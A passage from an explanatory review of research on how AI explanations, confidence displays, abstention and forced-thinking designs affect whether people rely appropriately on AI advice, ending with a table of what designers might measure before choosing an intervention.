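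The benefit of asking people to answer first also depends on what they see next. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with another option, such as the one the person was likely to pick. People accepted wrong advice about as often with these as with ordinary one-sided explanations. People who had already answered read why their own choice was worse than the AI's. The researchers suspect that this persuaded them and undid some of the benefit of answering first. In this experiment, whenever the AI was wrong, the option it was compared with was even worse. The comparison could therefore only make the wrong advice look better, so it would have misled a careful reader too.

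Making advice optional interrupts people less, but it does not seem to be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when people had to ask for the advice. Paying people for accuracy led them to seek advice less, decline somewhat more often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less than people without AI. The response to pay fits the inference reading, while the large remaining effect fits the shortcut reading. However, the AI's advice was usually wrong, which few people would expect of an assistant.

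Leaving out diagnostic explanations lowers the accuracy people can reach. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, it lowers the best score of someone who is 70% accurate alone from 83.2% to 80%. When explanations look equally sound for right and wrong answers, removing them doesn't lower the best score, and it keeps people who are more accurate than the AI from giving the explanations too much weight. Withholding explanations that are not diagnostic therefore makes sense on either view.

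### Making the explanation deserve belief

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to do this for vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Some users, including blind people, cannot see the picture and must rely on what the AI tells them about it. In one example, a model wrongly said that a photograph showed noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building without saying what time the clock showed.

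He and colleagues scored each explanation in two ways. For the first score, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions and answered them by looking at the picture. The score was the share of details it confirmed. The second score measured how well the explanation ruled out the other possible answers. One explanation for "noon" mentioned a clock only vaguely, which supports "afternoon" almost as well, so it scored 0.57. The team then multiplied the two scores.

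In the main test, people read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but did not see the picture. They judged whether the answer was right or said they were unsure, and the analysis excluded the unsure responses. About 30 people took part in each condition. Adding the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, and lowered belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points and rejection of right answers by 5.3 points.

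Trusting all advice more, or all advice less, could not have reduced both errors. People who saw real scores also did better than people who saw random numbers in the same place, so the content of the score mattered. This supports the view that accepting the advice is a reasonable inference, at least for people who cannot check the answer themselves.

The same study shows how much a designer can influence such people. Changing the score's label made little difference, but how closely the score matched the model's real accuracy explained about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy between versions. People would presumably follow a bad score too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that users may rely too much on the scores. On one set of photographs taken by blind people, GPT-4o's explanations tended to score slightly higher when its answers were marked wrong. The team attributes this to overly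 strict marking, but a designer would have to rule out a faulty score before showing it to anyone.

### Arguing both sides when the AI is unsure

Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive explanation in the experiment that started the dispute. When the AI was confident, the screen showed reasons for its answer only. When its confidence fell below a threshold, the screen also showed reasons for the runner-up. For the beer and book reviews, the threshold was about 89%, which split each set of 50 reviews in half. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of the 25 below it, so it was more likely to be wrong when the screen showed reasons for both answers.

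People heeded the explanation. On the unsure cases, they agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only reasons for its answer. If people simply used explanations as a shortcut, any reasons would raise acceptance, so this result favors the view that they take in some of an explanation's content.

But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, on the beer reviews (p = .31), the book reviews (p = .28) or the LSAT questions (p = .87). This is partly because someone who rejects the AI's answer on five more of the reviews it was unsure about, chosen at random, loses 3.6 right answers on average and avoids 1.4 wrong ones. Rejecting more answers helps only if most of them are wrong. Bansal and colleagues add that when the AI was confident, people had to find its rare mistakes, which may have been difficult and slow.

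The design also gave people little information, because showing both sides revealed nothing about the AI's confidence beyond the percentage already on the screen. This agrees with the reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, in which most explanations on the two review tasks added almost nothing to people's own judgment.

Users still liked the adaptive explanations. When experts wrote the explanations, 70% of people judging beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the adaptive explanations, although the accuracy scores showed no such benefit.

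*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against the AI's answer when the user's trust is high, whatever the AI's confidence. It predicts that this will reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than it increases rejection of right ones. That can only work where people trust the AI more than it deserves. On the fake hotel reviews, where the best policy was to copy nearly every AI answer, such arguments would probably have lowered people's scores.

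### Making checks cheaper

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can use sources to check an answer, and a contradiction alerts them to a problem without further research.

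Two 2026 papers report similar benefits from pointing to specific evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis behind them. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either program code or no explanation. These ratings may not carry over to decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel*, which studied people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

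Partial explanations more directly test whether people accept explained advice as a mental shortcut or because checking it takes too much effort. If a full explanation lets people stop thinking, leaving some of it out should make them think and help them catch errors. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

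People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations. This favors the view that people check advice more when checking takes less effort, because the full explanation left them the least work and protected them best. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that drawn routes helped people catch errors in hard mazes. People who enjoy effortful thinking again benefited more from the explanations. In both tasks, people can check the answer on the screen, so the result is a poor guide for a task such as hiring, where even a complete explanation leaves the answer in doubt.

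### Splitting advice by source

An interface can also make an explanation informative by showing what each source of evidence suggests. In the used-car experiment, showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted. The table shows the results.

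| | Overall advice only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants may have been reasonable to trust verdicts that agreed. But if agreement made them more confident, conflict should have made them less confident, and their decisions hardly changed when the verdicts conflicted. This one-sided response supports the shortcut reading. A possible defense is that the photo-based verdicts tended to favor "reasonable", so participants may not have seen a conflict as much of a warning.

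Agreement between the two verdicts also deserved less weight than it seemed to, because both came from separate requests to the same model, GPT-5.1, and could share the same mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating what a conflict means for the AI's reliability, and explaining why the two differ. Designers would need to measure whether conflicts predict errors before adopting the first suggestion, since this experiment was designed so that they did not.

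Making participants doubt the advice more would have been the wrong goal in this study, because they already rejected right advice more often (20.8% of all decisions) than wrong advice (9.7%). Even those who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, 8 points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

### Letting the system stay silent

An AI can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. In the running example, 160 of every 1,000 answers come with an unsound-looking explanation, and only half of those answers are right. On a yes-or-no question, that is no more informative than a coin flip, so a careful user loses nothing if the AI withholds them. Someone who is 70% accurate alone, and would otherwise accept every answer, would get 112 of the 160 right instead of 80.

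An AI's silence on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, where 455 people made eight decisions about matters such as retirement savings and credit cards. Half got AI advice on every decision. The others read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two decisions they saw only "No advice available." The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

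| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts who got advice every time became less willing to take it as the session went on, while those whose AI was sometimes silent did not. Silence seems to have prevented a decline more than it made people more willing to take advice. The difference between the responses of self-rated experts and everyone else was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else could be due to chance.

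If people had inferred that a selective adviser is a better one, its silence should have raised their confidence in its recommendations. Silence did not raise confidence significantly more among self-rated experts than among the others. Wolczynski and colleagues instead point to effort. Self-rated experts found the selective AI less tiring, at 2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. This supports the view that people accept advice to save the effort of checking it, but only weakly, because the team estimates that lower effort accounts for just 2.3 points of the rise in acceptance.

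The experiment cannot show whether silence protects people from wrong advice. The AI always recommended a good option, and the researchers chose at random when it would stay silent. If an AI stayed silent when it was likely to be wrong, the advice it did give would also be better, but this design deliberately excluded that effect.

### A better explanation against forced thinking

Suppose a designer uses methods like these to improve the explanations in the running example. The explanations still look sound for 90% of right answers, but for only 30% of wrong ones, down from 60%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers. The last two rows assume that the questions are yes-or-no, that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that people use the explanations as well as possible.

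| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that look sound | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers that look sound | 120 | 60 |
| Chance that a sound-looking answer is right | 0.857 | 0.923 |
| Accuracy of someone who is 70% accurate alone | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy of someone who is 85% accurate alone | 85.6% | 90.7% |

Someone who accepts every answer that looks sound now accepts half as many wrong ones, without working harder or changing any habit. This holds whether the habit came from careful reasoning or a quick impression.

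The change does not help people who accept any answer that comes with reasons, but the designer can help them by running the quality check first and showing only the explanations that pass. An explanation would then be a sign that the answer is probably right, and accepting explained answers would become a good rule. He and colleagues suggest similar research into systems that learn when to show or suppress explanations.

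A fall from 60% to 30% is optimistic, since the drop that He and colleagues measured was 15.4 points, about half as large. In this example, a 15-point drop would leave 90 wrong answers looking sound and raise the chance that a sound-looking answer is right to 0.889. The designer also has to make sure that explanations for right answers don't get worse. If those looked sound only 75% of the time, someone relying on them would reject 120 more right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones.

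Suppose the designer uses forced thinking instead, and it works as it did on the meal photographs. There, people were right about 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong and about 5 points less often when the AI was right. If the AI gave 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones, people would gain about 38 correct decisions and lose about 40.

One forcing design made people wait 30 seconds for each piece of advice. Over 1,000 answers that comes to more than eight hours, or $125 at $15 an hour, though people can spend some of the wait thinking. Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex. This comparison applies results from one task to another, so it is only a rough guide. But forced thinking takes users' time and effort on every answer, while most of the work of improving explanations falls to the designer.

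Forcing people to think is still worth the drawbacks where they can catch the AI's errors on their own but stop looking once they see its answer, as they did with the meals, and where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### What to measure before choosing

No intervention is safe to adopt by default. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people told right advice from wrong. The interventions helped in 7, did harm in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6.

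The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions for language models. At least some versions of each reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the interventions generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it inappropriately. An interface can therefore reduce overreliance and still be a bad choice.

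Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend starting with a pilot group that gets no explanations. The group's decisions show what its members already know, so the designer can choose the explanations that would add the most. When the team compared four types of explanation for the biopsy decision, showing similar past cases was more informative on its own than scoring each feature's influence. But none of the four added much to the physicians' simulated decisions.

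A choice in the table is wrong if a trial comparing the same advice with and without the change shows the sign listed in the last column.

| Measure first | What the result recommends | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI and of unaided users, on the same cases | If the AI is much better, state its accuracy and make following it easy. If users are better, avoid anything that raises acceptance across the board | People score below the better of the two fixed rules, always or never following the AI |
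| How much a perfect user could gain by judging case by case | If the gain is small, spend nothing on explanations. If it is large, find out what users are missing | Random highlights or a plain accuracy figure help as much as the explanation |
| How often explanations look sound for right answers and for wrong ones | If the rates are close, withhold the explanations. If they differ, show them and try to widen the gap | Acceptance of right and wrong advice rises by about the same amount |
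| The AI's accuracy by kind of case and by its own confidence | Show accuracy for the kind of case. Argue both sides or stay silent where the AI is weakest | Agreement falls on the flagged cases but accuracy does not rise |
| Whether agreement between sources predicts right answers | Show separate verdicts only if it does, and say what a conflict means | People accept more when sources agree and change nothing when they conflict |
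| Time a check takes, the share of errors it finds and the value of a right answer | If a check costs more than it is worth, add sources, drawn routes or cited evidence | People spend longer on each case but accept as many wrong answers |
| Errors people catch alone but miss once they see the advice | If there are many, ask for their answer first or delay the advice | People reject more right answers than the errors they catch are worth, or start avoiding the tool |
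| How users rate their own skill | If most think themselves expert, try an AI that stays silent on its weakest answers | Less confident users stop taking good advice |
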